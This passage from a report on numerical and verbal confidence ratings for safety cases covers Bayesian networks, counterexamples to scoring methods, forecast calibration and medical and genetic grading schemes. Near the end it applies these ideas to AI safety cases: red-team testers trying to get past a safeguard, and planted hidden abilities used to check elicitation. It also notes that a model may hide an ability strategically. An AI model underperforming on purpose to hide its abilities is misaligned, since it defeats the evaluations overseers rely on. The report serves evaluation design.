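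In the testing example, a copied network would have arrows from the specification, the oracle and the test result to the claim that the program is correct. It would have no arrow from the specification to the oracle, so it would not represent how a mistake in the specification can also make the oracle wrong. It would also lack the arrow from the program to the test result, which makes the result evidence about the program. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that drawing the right network takes "a creative act" by someone who understands the system.

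Hobbs and Lloyd's rules don't remove this difficulty. If the supports are independent, noisy-OR without leakage reduces the confidence in each support by its weight, then multiplies the resulting doubts. Noisy-AND without leakage and with weights of 1 multiplies the confidence figures. A tree of such nodes therefore repeats the simple formulas with more settings. Standard templates have a similar problem. Graydon and Holloway found one whose result barely changed when confidence in the list of hazards fell sharply. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Hobbs and Lloyd build the network itself as the argument, which at least lets the author draw arrows between branches.

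Denney and colleagues also list dependence between lines of argument as an unsolved difficulty, along with whether the network's independence assumptions are valid. A reviewer who receives a network should look for arrows between branches and, if there are none, ask whether any two pieces of evidence came from the same people, tools or documents.

### How many judgments a network needs

A node with two possible states needs one probability for each combination of states of its parents, the nodes that point to it. If the parents also have two states each, two parents require 4 probabilities, five require 32 and ten require 1,024. The four-node testing network needs 9, and adding testability raises this to 13. If a node and its two parents all use five-level labels, there are 25 combinations of parent labels. Each combination needs four probabilities (the fifth follows from the others), so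 the node needs 100. Weighted averages and noisy rules exist largely to avoid specifying so many probabilities. A noisy-OR with ten supports needs only ten weights and a leakage figure.

Diemert and Weber estimate that Hobbs and Lloyd's method would take 971 decisions for an argument with about 350 parts if the assessor made every choice herself. They estimate 480 if software fills in default weights and leakage for four out of five steps. This saves work, but it leaves the argument with numbers that nobody has judged. They also model the argument as a simple tree, so neither figure includes the work of finding causes that different branches share.

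There is a little evidence that experts can supply such numbers, but it comes from one engineer's experience, which is thin support for a method that may require hundreds of judgments. That engineer, the only one in Diemert and colleagues' interviews with a positive view of numerical methods, had used Bayesian networks. Barrett and colleagues note that the engineer found experts could give useful opinions both on starting probabilities and on what should follow from them.

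Another risk is that the output can look more precise than the inputs justify. BlackBerry QNX, a software supplier, warns that estimates of "about 60%" and "about 75%" can produce a confidence figure of 78.73662772635%. But it also points out that without numbers, assessors have less scope for sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see which ones matter. Rushby compares this to trying out "what if" questions in a spreadsheet.

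Guiochet and colleagues recommend a tornado graph, which shows how much the answer changes when each input goes from its lowest to its highest plausible value while the others stay fixed. The table shows the effect of halving and doubling seven of the nine judgments in the four-node testing network, one at a time. Before any change, the doubt about a program that has passed its tests is 0.22%.

| Judgment | Starting value | Doubt if halved | Doubt if doubled |
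|---|---|---|---|
| A bad oracle passes an incorrect program | 30% | 0.13% | 0.39% |
| The specification is incorrect | 1% | 0.14% | 0.37% |
| The program is incorrect if the specification is | 50% | 0.14% | 0.37% |
| The program is incorrect despite a correct specification | 1% | 0.18% | 0.29% |
| A correct oracle passes an incorrect program | 5% | 0.19% | 0.27% |
| The oracle is bad despite a correct specification | 5% | 0.21% | 0.24% |
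| The oracle is correct despite an incorrect specification | 2% | 0.22% | 0.22% |

The judgment at the top is the entry that was apparently wrong in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation. A developer could investigate it by planting known faults in programs and counting how many the tests miss. The judgment at the bottom isn't worth even a few hours of an expert's time.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Doubling the top two judgments together raises the doubt to 0.69%, well above the result of doubling either alone. Littlewood and Wright worked with formulas partly because they feared that someone who only calculated numerical results would overlook the odd cases and trust the output too much.

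The arrows are also judgments, so an assessor should vary them as well as the numbers. Deleting the arrow from the specification to the oracle gave a doubt of 0.10%, lower than any figure in the table. An assessor who had left that arrow out would not have discovered how much it mattered by halving and doubling every number.

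## Testing whether calculated confidence can be trusted

Varying the numbers and arrows in a network shows an assessor which judgments matter most, but not whether the method turns good judgments into a sensible answer. In 2016, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined this question for twelve methods proposed in fifteen papers. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a closely related theory, and one used a weighted average.

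For each method, they first tried to repeat the inventors' worked example to make sure they had understood it. They then changed the facts of the example and looked for a result that no sensible engineer would accept. They kept the original weights and formulas, which made it hard for an inventor to reply that they had misused the method.

Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten examples at least in part, two of them only with help from the inventors because the papers did not give the formulas. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three, because two of the papers had no reproducible example and they didn't understand the statements in Hobbs and Lloyd's example well enough to alter them.

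A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still beat unaided judgment on average, but say that only experiments or historical studies could show this. Only two of the twelve methods had been tested with people, one in a student experiment and the other in a survey. The survey asked 21 safety experts to watch a presentation about the method and say whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but their favorable opinion doesn't show that the method works.

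### A failed part that barely lowers the score

One of the methods, by Ayoub and colleagues, rates how sufficient the evidence is that each hazard is controlled, then averages the ratings. In Graydon and Holloway's version of the example, a system has 21 hazards. Engineers have eliminated 20 of them and have a mathematical proof for each, rated 0.8. The evidence for the last hazard is rated 0.815, so the average is 0.801.

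Suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, making the proof for that hazard worthless. The hazard's rating drops to 0.05, but the average only falls to 0.765. Suppose instead that all the proofs are sound, but operating records show that the last hazard occurs far more often than the safety limit allows. The average is then 0.777. The inventors gave no exact rule for accepting a system, but they rejected one argument because its uncertainty was high compared with its sufficiency. By that standard, both systems are acceptable.

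Six of the twelve methods could hide a failure in this way. In Denney and colleagues' network for the NASA drone, confidence in the safety claim fell only from mostly "high" to mostly "medium" when the airspeed probe was set to fail more often than the argument allows.

Another method combined a proof about the software in an airport X-ray machine with a failed test of the same software, which left belief and disbelief at 49% each. A routine code inspection that found nothing wrong then raised belief to 51%. But a wrong compiler setting could explain all three results, because the proof and the inspection cover only the source code, while the test runs the compiled program. Engineers normally investigate a failed test before accepting it, and they could use a respectable overall score as an excuse not to.

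### Splitting one claim into ten

Suppose an argument has two equally weighted claims, one rated 95% and the other 50%. Their average is 72.5%. If the author splits the first claim into ten smaller ones, each rated 95%, the average of the eleven claims rises to 90.9%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

Authors often have to choose how to divide hazards, because "the valve sticks" can be one hazard or two (stuck open and stuck closed). Graydon and Holloway found three methods whose results depended on this choice. To illustrate the problem, they merged the nineteen hazards with sound proofs into one, leaving three hazards in all. They report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079, so the method would now reject the same system.

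That figure is wrong. The three remaining ratings are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which average 0.555. Dividing their sum by 21, the number of hazards before the merger, gives 0.079. With 0.555, uncertainty is 0.075, so the method would probably still accept the system. The criticism still holds in a weaker form, because changing how the hazards are counted lowers the score by more than a quarter.

### A hazard list that hardly matters

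Showing that engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list is useful only if the list is reasonably complete. Zhao and colleagues' example network includes 85% confidence that the list is complete, and gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway got 89.996% when they raised confidence in the list to 99.9%, and still got 86.404% when they cut it to 0.1%.

The three results lie on a straight line, on which confidence in safety equals 86.4% plus 3.6% times confidence in the list. Confidence in the list can therefore change the result by at most 3.6 percentage points, and an assessor who is certain that the list is incomplete would still be more than 86% confident in safety. The network's settings give the list little weight, even though the whole argument depends on it.

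Cyra and Górski's method can understate confidence in a system's safety, because it multiplies belief across hazards when all of them need to be controlled. With twenty hazards, an assessor can be certain about four, have very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three, and still get "very low confidence" that the system is safe. If she has only high confidence about most of them, the result is no confidence at all. Good evidence that one hazard is *not* under control gives the same result, so a manager can't tell from the rating whether there is a known danger or only ordinary doubt.

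A network can also lose information before any calculation starts. One pattern, from the SERENE project, describes how often a system fails and how severe its failures are, but not which rate belongs to which severity. Graydon and Holloway imagined two systems with the same four failure rates and four severity levels. The worst failure is extremely rare in the first system and the most common in the second. With their numbers, the expected harm is about a million times greater in the second system, but the network represents the two identically.

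### Does checking the logic first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby say these counterexamples do not apply to their 2025 method, because the logical review and the search for defeaters come before any calculation. Assessors would reject the worthless proof in the review and treat the operating records as a defeater, so the calculation would not average either problem away.

The method's formulas also help. They weight each part by its share of the risk, so if the claim rated 95% covers half the risk, splitting it into ten gives each piece 5% of the weight and the average stays at 72.5%. They also multiply by the assessor's confidence in conditions such as the completeness of the hazard list. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an assessor would be 90% confident if the list were complete, and is 85% confident that it is, so her overall confidence is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. If her confidence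 in the list is 0.1%, the result is 0.09%. This is a lower limit, because a system can be safe even if its hazard list is poor, but it is far more sensible than 86%.

This answers the counterexamples well, but it depends on reviewers noticing what is wrong. If they miss the bad premises in the proof, they will give it high confidence, and no formula will correct their mistake.

The reply also doesn't show that the remaining numbers are calibrated. Suppose an argument needs seven independent claims and the assessor gives each of them 95%, but only 80% of the claims she rates this way are true. She will report 70% confidence in the conclusion, when the right figure is 21%. Nothing in her calculation is absurd, and it would pass every test that Graydon and Holloway devised.

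Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their figures mainly for weighing cost against confidence and seeing how confidence is spread across an argument. An assessor who is equally overconfident about every part of a case can still find the weakest part, but can't tell whether the whole case reaches 95% confidence.

### What practitioners do instead

The 19 people in Diemert and colleagues' interview study had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. One interviewer asked everyone the same questions, and two analysts separately labelled the topics in each transcript before comparing their labels.

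| Way of gaining confidence | People who had used it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Looking for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Questioning each step of the argument in turn | 5 |
| Numerical methods, on a real system | 2 |

Fourteen of the group had used the results to explain a case to other people, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy. Most of the group therefore had little experience with the use that most of the twelve numerical methods were intended for.

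One participant's team had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it first looked systematically for defeaters. The team then found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. This is the most concrete success anyone in the study reported. It doesn't show that looking for defeaters works better than other methods, because any fresh and determined review might have found the same problems.

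Thirteen of the 19 saw extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence. Diemert and Weber responded in 2026 by estimating that the extra work would take 13 to 26 hours for an argument of about 350 parts. Their estimate comes from a mathematical model, not a trial on a real case. The argument's size is realistic because it is based on six published cases with 261 to 503 parts. The estimated hours grow roughly in proportion to the argument's size, reaching 23 to 45 for about 600 parts.

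Some methods would take much longer. According to Graydon and Holloway, Zhao and colleagues' network requires nine probabilities for each step of reasoning. Diemert and Weber's model has 226 steps, so applying the network to it would take more than 2,000 probabilities. Diemert and Weber's Certus language requires about 10,000 decisions in the worst case, when every step has a complete custom rule. They estimate that this would take 270 hours, but their stated timings imply about 94.

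The lower estimates assume that software fills in most of the settings, but its suggestions can bring back the faults that Graydon and Holloway found. Diemert and Weber suppose that when a claim in Hobbs and Lloyd's method needs all its supports, the software divides the weight equally among them. If one support is false, confidence in the claim is then 50% with two supports and 95% with twenty, even though the claim can't be true without that support.

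They also give a default of 1 for leakage, which would make every such claim certainly false, whatever the evidence. This is probably a slip for 0, and it doesn't affect their count of decisions, but it would make the assessment pointless for anyone who copied the defaults into a tool.

### Have verbal ratings been tested any better?

The evidence here doesn't favour verbal methods over calculation. Every practitioner interviewed relied on review, but Diemert and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers reach the right verdict or agree with each other. One participant thought that engineers trust review too much. Nine wondered how anyone could become confident in a confidence assessment, including a verbal one. For example, people who search for defeaters have no rule for when to stop.

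Graydon and Holloway share the interviewees' fear that readers will trust baseless numbers too much. This justifies caution about numbers, but it doesn't make strength labels reliable.

Cyra and Górski's student experiment provides some evidence about verbal ratings. They gave 31 master's students a two-hour lecture and then divided them into three groups. Each student rated the conclusions of five simple arguments, using verbal scales for the decision and for their confidence in it, and later rated some of the same conclusions again.

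The typical difference between a student's first and second ratings ranged from 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the kind of argument and the scale. These are root-mean-square figures, which give extra weight to large differences. If no rating moved by more than one category, 0.62 would mean that about 38% of them moved. A figure of 1.03 means that some moved by more than one category.

The students' ratings differed from the formula's results by 0.66 to 1.10 categories, about as much as they differed from the students' own earlier ratings. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same ratings to tune the formula, which would make it look more accurate than it is. Experienced assessors may also reason differently from students. The experiment tested whether the formula matches people's ratings, not whether either is correct.

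These figures measure how much each student disagreed with herself. Two people would probably disagree more, because they differ in experience as well as varying from day to day. On a scale of weak, moderate and strong, a shift of one category could easily change a decision.

An agreement study should collect ratings before the reviewers talk. The two analysts in the interview study were labelling topics rather than rating arguments. They agreed on an average of 57% of their detailed labels for each passage when they worked separately, and on 97% after discussion. The second figure alone would make the labels seem much easier to apply than they were.

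Graydon and Holloway propose three kinds of research, all of which would suit verbal ratings equally well:

- Several people rate the same argument with the same method, to see whether they get similar results.
- Different teams write acceptable arguments for the same system, to see whether the rating depends on how the author happened to arrange the case.
- Researchers compare past ratings with later accidents, to see whether the systems with higher ratings had fewer.

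Only the third test can show that a rating is right. Someone who always answers "medium" is perfectly consistent, but their ratings give no information. The third test is also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

### Extreme cases to try on any method

Graydon and Holloway suggest testing a new numerical method on extreme cases like theirs first. Labels can be tested the same way, without data. The table applies six such cases to three simple rules: taking the weakest label, taking the most common label, and scoring the labels and averaging the scores. The first, second and fourth cases come from the counterexamples, and the others follow from the rules of probability.

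| Change to the argument | What should happen to the conclusion | Weakest label | Most common label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence refutes one of twenty subclaims, all needed | It gets the lowest rating | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The author splits a strong claim into ten, with the same evidence | Nothing | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The author cites the same test report twice | Nothing | Passes | Fails | Fails |
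| Nobody trusts the hazard list | It loses the support that depended on the list | Passes, if the list is one of the supports | Fails | Fails |
| The argument needs twenty independent claims, each 90% likely | It rates far below 90% (the exact figure is 12%) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A second, independent argument supports a moderate conclusion | It rises | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Taking the weakest label does best of the three methods, although it is the crudest. It ignores the number of supports, so an organisation that uses it could count them separately and require a higher rating for each one when an argument needs many.

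The last case is there to catch excessive caution. A method that called every argument "weak" would pass the other five.

Some faults lie in the questions that assessors answer, so changing the ratings won't reveal them. In one method, assessors judge a list of hazards partly by answering whether a different person checked it, whether attendance records exist for the safety workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who have a long record of incompetence, worked independently, and attended every workshop. Assessors would confidently answer yes to each question, because a record of incompetence is also information on competence, and the list would get the highest rating.

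A company can test its own forms in the same way, by inventing the worst case that would still earn good answers. For an AI model, the developer might have run a capability test on time, documented it fully and had an outsider check it, but tested an earlier version of the model. If the form still gives a label of "strong", it needs a question about which version the developer tested.

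## Calibrating strength labels against outcomes

A reviewer can try extreme cases on a form in an afternoon, but they won't tell her how often the claims she calls "strong" are true. For that she needs claims whose answers eventually arrive. A company that wants such a record has to go through five steps:

1. Attach each label to a range of probabilities for a definite event, and name the date and the person who will decide whether the event happened.
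2. Record the label before anyone knows the answer, preferably with a number inside its range.
3. Resolve every recorded claim on the date, including the embarrassing ones.
4. Compare the share of claims that proved true under each label with the label's range.
5. Revise the range or correct the rater, then check the revision on new claims.

Researchers have tried to skip the second step by adding numbers afterwards. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) built on a method in which analysts read old intelligence forecasts and supply the probabilities the words seem to imply. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these probabilities were strongly correlated with the analysts' own forecasts. A score based on them may therefore measure the analysts'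 judgment instead of the original forecasters'.

In the last step, the company can either change what a label means or give reviewers feedback. Suppose "strong" means at least 90%, but only 80 of 100 claims with that label prove true. If every reviewer's record looks like this, the company can redefine "strong" as about 80%. The label will then be accurate, but it won't be enough for a decision that needs 99% confidence. If one reviewer accounts for most of the failures, the company can keep the range, but it needs to show that reviewer her record.

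### Scoring the record

For a single claim, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A rater who says 90% scores 0.01 when the claim is true and 0.81 when it is false. If she says 50%, she scores 0.25 either way.

Under this formula, a rater gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes a claim is 70% likely and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 90% to sound decisive or 50% to be safe would worsen it to 0.25.

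A rater's average score also splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the share of claims that prove true multiplied by the share that prove false. It measures how hard the claims were, and the rater can't change it. The other two parts require grouping the claims by the probability the rater gave them. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate, and miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the stated probability. Both averages weight each group by its size. The table applies this to the three raters from the start, who each assessed 100 claims, 80 of them true.

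| Rater | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Bill | 0.160 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.134 |
| Carla | 0.160 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.176 |

Compared with Bill, Carla loses only through miscalibration and Ann only through a lack of discrimination.

### Forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored an unusually long record of 1,514 forecasts, which 15 Canadian analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts added a number out of ten to their words, choosing from nine fixed values. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

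The unit had planned to score its judgments, but about three in five were excluded. Its reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which only 2,315 were plain forecasts; the rest were explanatory or conditional. Analysts had put numbers on 1,943 of the forecasts, leaving out those with words as vague as "could" or "might". Two experts from outside the division found clear outcomes for 1,562 of these. Mandel and Barnes dropped another 48, mostly because a team had written them, which left 1,514.

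The remaining forecasts were very good. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas assigning every event the overall rate as its probability would have scored 0.240. In a randomly chosen pair of one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. The average Brier score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes added the unclear outcomes at intermediate values, and to 0.097 in a separate check that treated the vague forecasts as 50%, so the exclusions don't explain the good results.

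The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, because their probabilities were too close to 50%. Mandel and Barnes corrected it with a formula that raises the odds to a power:

corrected odds = (stated odds)^2.2

A forecast of 75% has odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%. Rounding each result to the nearest value on the unit's scale gives a simple conversion table.

| Analyst's value (out of 10) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
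|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected value | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 |

The correction reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But Mandel and Barnes fitted the power of 2.2 to the same forecasts on which they measured this improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new forecasts. They also warn other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasting record.

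A safety reviewer should be especially wary of the last column. The formula turns 90% into 99.2%, which rounding then turns into 100%. This removes the small remaining doubt on which a decision about catastrophe depends, though it hardly affects an average Brier score.

The analysts' underconfidence is surprising, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found political experts to be overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains the difference. Tetlock's experts knew that their answers would be anonymous, whereas the analysts had to defend theirs to managers and sceptical officials. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and translated into numbers. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that the topics were simply easy. So verbal labels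 can be well calibrated, at least for forecasts about the next year or so by people who are accountable for them.

Analysts' forecasts are also easier to check than safety engineers' ratings, because analysts don't act on their own forecasts. If a reviewer rates a safeguard "weak" and the developer repairs it, the later result provides little evidence about whether the rating was right. Each recorded claim therefore has to refer to a fixed version of the system.

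### Grades of medical evidence

GRADE is a widely used system for rating bodies of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers consider the risk of bias in the trials, how precise and consistent the results are, and how directly they bear on the question. A "high" grade means the reviewers are confident that the estimated effect of a treatment is close to the true effect.

Nobody can look up the true effect, so Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, instead checked whether the estimate stayed much the same as new trials came in. They began with 50 bodies of evidence that had eventually earned a "high" grade in Cochrane reviews of medical trials. They cut each one off at earlier points, such as after the first four or six trials, to produce 160 dossiers. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the dossiers,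 two to each, without knowing the final result. Gartlehner and colleagues called an estimate stable if its statistical significance didn't change and its size remained similar to the final one, with three definitions of "similar".

In an earlier survey, producers and users of medical reviews expected at least 86% of "high" estimates to remain stable, and at most 33% of those with the lowest grade. Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% of "high" estimates were stable, depending on how they defined stability. Of the estimates with the lowest grade, 54% were stable even under the strictest definition. The share of stable "moderate" estimates matched expectations.

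The shortfall for "high" is less certain than it looks, because only 17 dossiers received that grade, of which 12 were stable on the strictest definition. A grade with a true rate of 86% would have 12 or fewer stable dossiers out of 17 about 8% of the time even if the dossiers were independent, and some of these came from the same set of trials. The design also made the low grades look better than they should. Every body of evidence in the study eventually became strong, so its early trials may have been better than most, and the final estimate included those same trials.

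Poor discrimination is a more serious finding. When Gartlehner and colleagues compared a stable estimate with an unstable one, the stable one had the better grade only 56% to 58% of the time, again counting ties as half. The figure expected by chance is 50%, and the Canadian analysts achieved 94%. Giving each grade the most favourable figure within its expected range produced satisfactory calibration on two of the three definitions. It did not change discrimination, because changing the numbers doesn't change the order of the grades.

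Later evidence is more favourable to the grades. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) found that evidence graded high changed less often than evidence graded low, although the size of the estimated effects did not differ systematically between the two (*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*).

### Odds for DNA variants

Clinical geneticists have gone furthest in tying strength labels to numbers. They must decide whether a variant in a patient's DNA is pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign. In 2015 two American professional bodies issued guidelines that label each piece of evidence "supporting", "moderate", "strong" or "very strong" and list the combinations that justify a verdict. *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes* notes that these rules came from clinical consensus.

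*Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the rules made sense as probabilities. It gave each label a likelihood ratio equal to the square of the one below it, so two "supporting" pieces of evidence make a "moderate", two "moderate" make a "strong", and two "strong" make a "very strong". Only 2 of the 18 combinations in the guidelines were inconsistent with this scheme, which shows that the clinicians had been reasoning in roughly consistent odds, although they hadn't written any down.

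The scheme also lets assessors add scores. In *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker convert the labels into points proportional to the logarithm of the odds. Adding scores for labels is normally meaningless, but it is valid here because the distances between the labels are defined.

| Label | Points | Likelihood ratio, prior of 10% | Likelihood ratio, prior of 4.41% | Probability from one piece, prior of 4.41% |
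|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 10% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.79 | 21% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 61% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 | 98% |

The ratios differ between the two columns because the combinations must reach the same final probability from different prior probabilities. In both versions, one strong and one moderate piece of evidence bring a variant to about 90%, the threshold for "likely pathogenic". A single piece of "strong" evidence leaves the lower-prior variant at only 61%. That same piece would be "moderate" on the forensic scale, where "strong" starts at a ratio of 1,000.

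This shows that the labels can have consistent odds, but not that any particular piece of evidence has the odds its label implies. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) examined this for 13 computer programs that score how likely a variant is to be harmful.

They collected 11,834 variants that laboratories had already classified and removed any they knew the programs had been trained on. For each score a program could give, they used variants with similar scores to compare how common that score was among pathogenic and benign variants, which gave a likelihood ratio. They set the cutoff for each label where the lower end of the ratio's statistical uncertainty, not just the best estimate, met the required ratio. They then tested the cutoffs on 9,114 variants classified later. Every program that had reached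 "strong" for pathogenicity met the standard again, and the only failure at "moderate" was marginal.

Calibration corrected some serious mistakes. The developers of CADD, one of the programs, recommended treating a score of 20 or more as a sign of harm. Pejaver and colleagues found that a score of 20 has a likelihood ratio of 0.157, which is moderate evidence that the variant is harmless. The cutoff flagged 65% of a large set of rare variants, although only an estimated 4.41% of the set is pathogenic. Calibration also showed that four programs could give "strong" evidence of harm, though the guidelines had allowed computer predictions to count only as "supporting".

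Pejaver and colleagues also tell laboratories to choose a program before seeing its result. Otherwise a laboratory could run all 13 and report the most convenient answer. An AI developer could do the same with a set of capability tests.

Geneticists could do this because they have thousands of similar cases whose answers become known from other evidence, and because a program can rescore old cases in seconds. But those answers are expert classifications rather than direct observations. The guidelines allow laboratories to use computer predictions when classifying cases, so some answers may depend partly on the programs being tested.

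A calibrated label can also fail on cases unlike those in the reference set. REVEL is one of the four programs that reached "strong", but *REVEL Is Better at Predicting Pathogenicity of Loss-of-Function than Gain-of-Function Variants* reports that its accuracy depends on how a variant alters the protein. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* therefore tests separate cutoffs for individual genes. Combining labels can also mislead if the pieces of evidence depend on one another. *OtoVCE*, a recent system for variants that affect hearing, assumes they are independent and adds the logarithms of their ratios. The paper notes that the guidelines cap the total weight of computer predictions, which limits the error if those predictions overlap.

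### Why claims about catastrophe can't be calibrated directly

No AI company will have 11,834 deployments with known outcomes, and waiting for even a few catastrophes to learn from would be unacceptable. A clean record is also weak evidence. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95% level. Ruling out rates above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, the same number as for SIL 3.

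A million harmless conversations with a model are poor evidence about a determined attacker, because they come from one model and mostly from people with no wish to cause harm. Even if we count each conversation as a trial, a million of them would limit the risk only to about 3 in a million per conversation, so as many as 3,000 harmful conversations would remain plausible in the next billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered whether a developer's record could make up for limited testing. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer started with no opinion about its success rate, the expected probability of success next time is

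(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For AI, this formula would give 11/12, or 92%, after ten deployments without a catastrophe. Reaching 99.9% would take 998. Few people really have no opinion beforehand, and most would start well above the 50% that the formula gives before any deployments. In that case, most of their final confidence comes from their starting opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer is prepared to test a system for a thousand hours and wants to believe that it will typically run for a million before failing. To reach that conclusion, she essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

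They think even these results are optimistic, because the formula treats every project as a repeat of the same trial. Software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two products are, and surprises become more likely as a design becomes more novel. The assumption is especially hard to justify for a developer whose new model is much more capable than the last.

Even ordinary claims take many cases to check. Suppose a reviewer's "strong" claims are really true at rate p₁, and a company wants to rule out a lower rate p₀. For an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

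n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

resolved claims.

| True rate | Rate to rule out | Independent claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | About 20 |
| 95% | 80% | About 40 |
| 95% | 90% | About 240 |
| 99% | 98% | About 1,300 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | About 13,000 |

A company can therefore detect gross overconfidence within months, but will probably never establish that "strong" means 99.9%.

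### AI subclaims that resolve

Some subclaims of an AI safety case can resolve even if its top claim never does. The three below are proposals, and their figures are only examples.

| Claim to rate | How it resolves | What would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will get this model above 40% on a named hacking benchmark within six months | Two new teams try, with a fixed budget and any prompts, tools or further training | The teams make little effort, so the claim survives by default |
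| Outside testers will not get past this safeguard in 200 hours of work | The testers show a prohibited answer, or run out of time | The developer repairs the safeguard during the test |
| The independent reviewer will not uphold any defeater against this subclaim | The reviewer gives a written ruling by a set date | The reviewer knows the label or depends on the author for work |

The first claim tests whether the original team brought out the model's full ability, which often determines how strongly a low score counts as evidence. The second tests the safeguard itself, as far as the testers' skill allows. The third is the easiest to collect, but it rests on a reviewer's opinion, and a claim may be false even if the reviewer upheld no objection to it.

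Authors should not be the only people who rate such claims. *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions* found that researchers overestimated the chance that a conference would accept their papers. If a quarter of papers are accepted, giving each a 25% chance results in a Brier score of 0.1875, while giving each an 80% chance results in 0.49. Comparing a safety case author's ratings with an outsider's on the same claims would show whether developers have the same bias.

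Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts predicted whether repeat experiments would confirm earlier laboratory findings. Their 773 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. None of the repeat studies confirmed the earlier findings, but there were only five, so the forecasts are weaker evidence about the experts' judgment than 773 forecasts of separate studies would be.

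A developer that rates 20 safety subclaims for each of four models a year will have 240 ratings after three years, but their outcomes may not be independent. If one overlooked trick breaks six safeguards, those six failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Companies could get more independent cases by pooling their records, if they all used "strong" for the same range of probabilities.

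A developer that hides known abilities in models to check its elicitation can also use those models to calibrate a test, as the geneticists did with their programs. If testers find the ability in all n models, the plausible rate of missing it is at most about 3/n. Assuming that a model without the ability always fails the test, a failure then favors the absence of the ability by a likelihood ratio of at least about n/3. Thirty models could support a ratio of 10. The geneticists' "strong", at 33.5, would require about 100 models, and the forensic "strong" would require about 3,000. These figures apply only to abilities like the planted ones, and a model that hides an ability strategically may do it better than one trained to hide it.

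### From subclaims to the top claim

A record of resolved subclaims would have shown that the assessor described earlier was overconfident, since only 80% of the claims she rated 95% likely proved true. Of the first 40 such claims to be resolved, about eight would have been false instead of the expected two.

A good record on subclaims that resolve gives less support to a reviewer's confidence in the top claim, because the top claim also depends on subclaims that never resolve. Suppose a safety case requires both that a safeguard will resist attackers and that the hazard list omits no route to catastrophe. A reviewer with an excellent record on safeguards assigns 95% to the first claim. She assigns 50% to the second, which nobody can resolve. Her confidence that both are true must then lie between 45% and 50%, however good her record on safeguards is.

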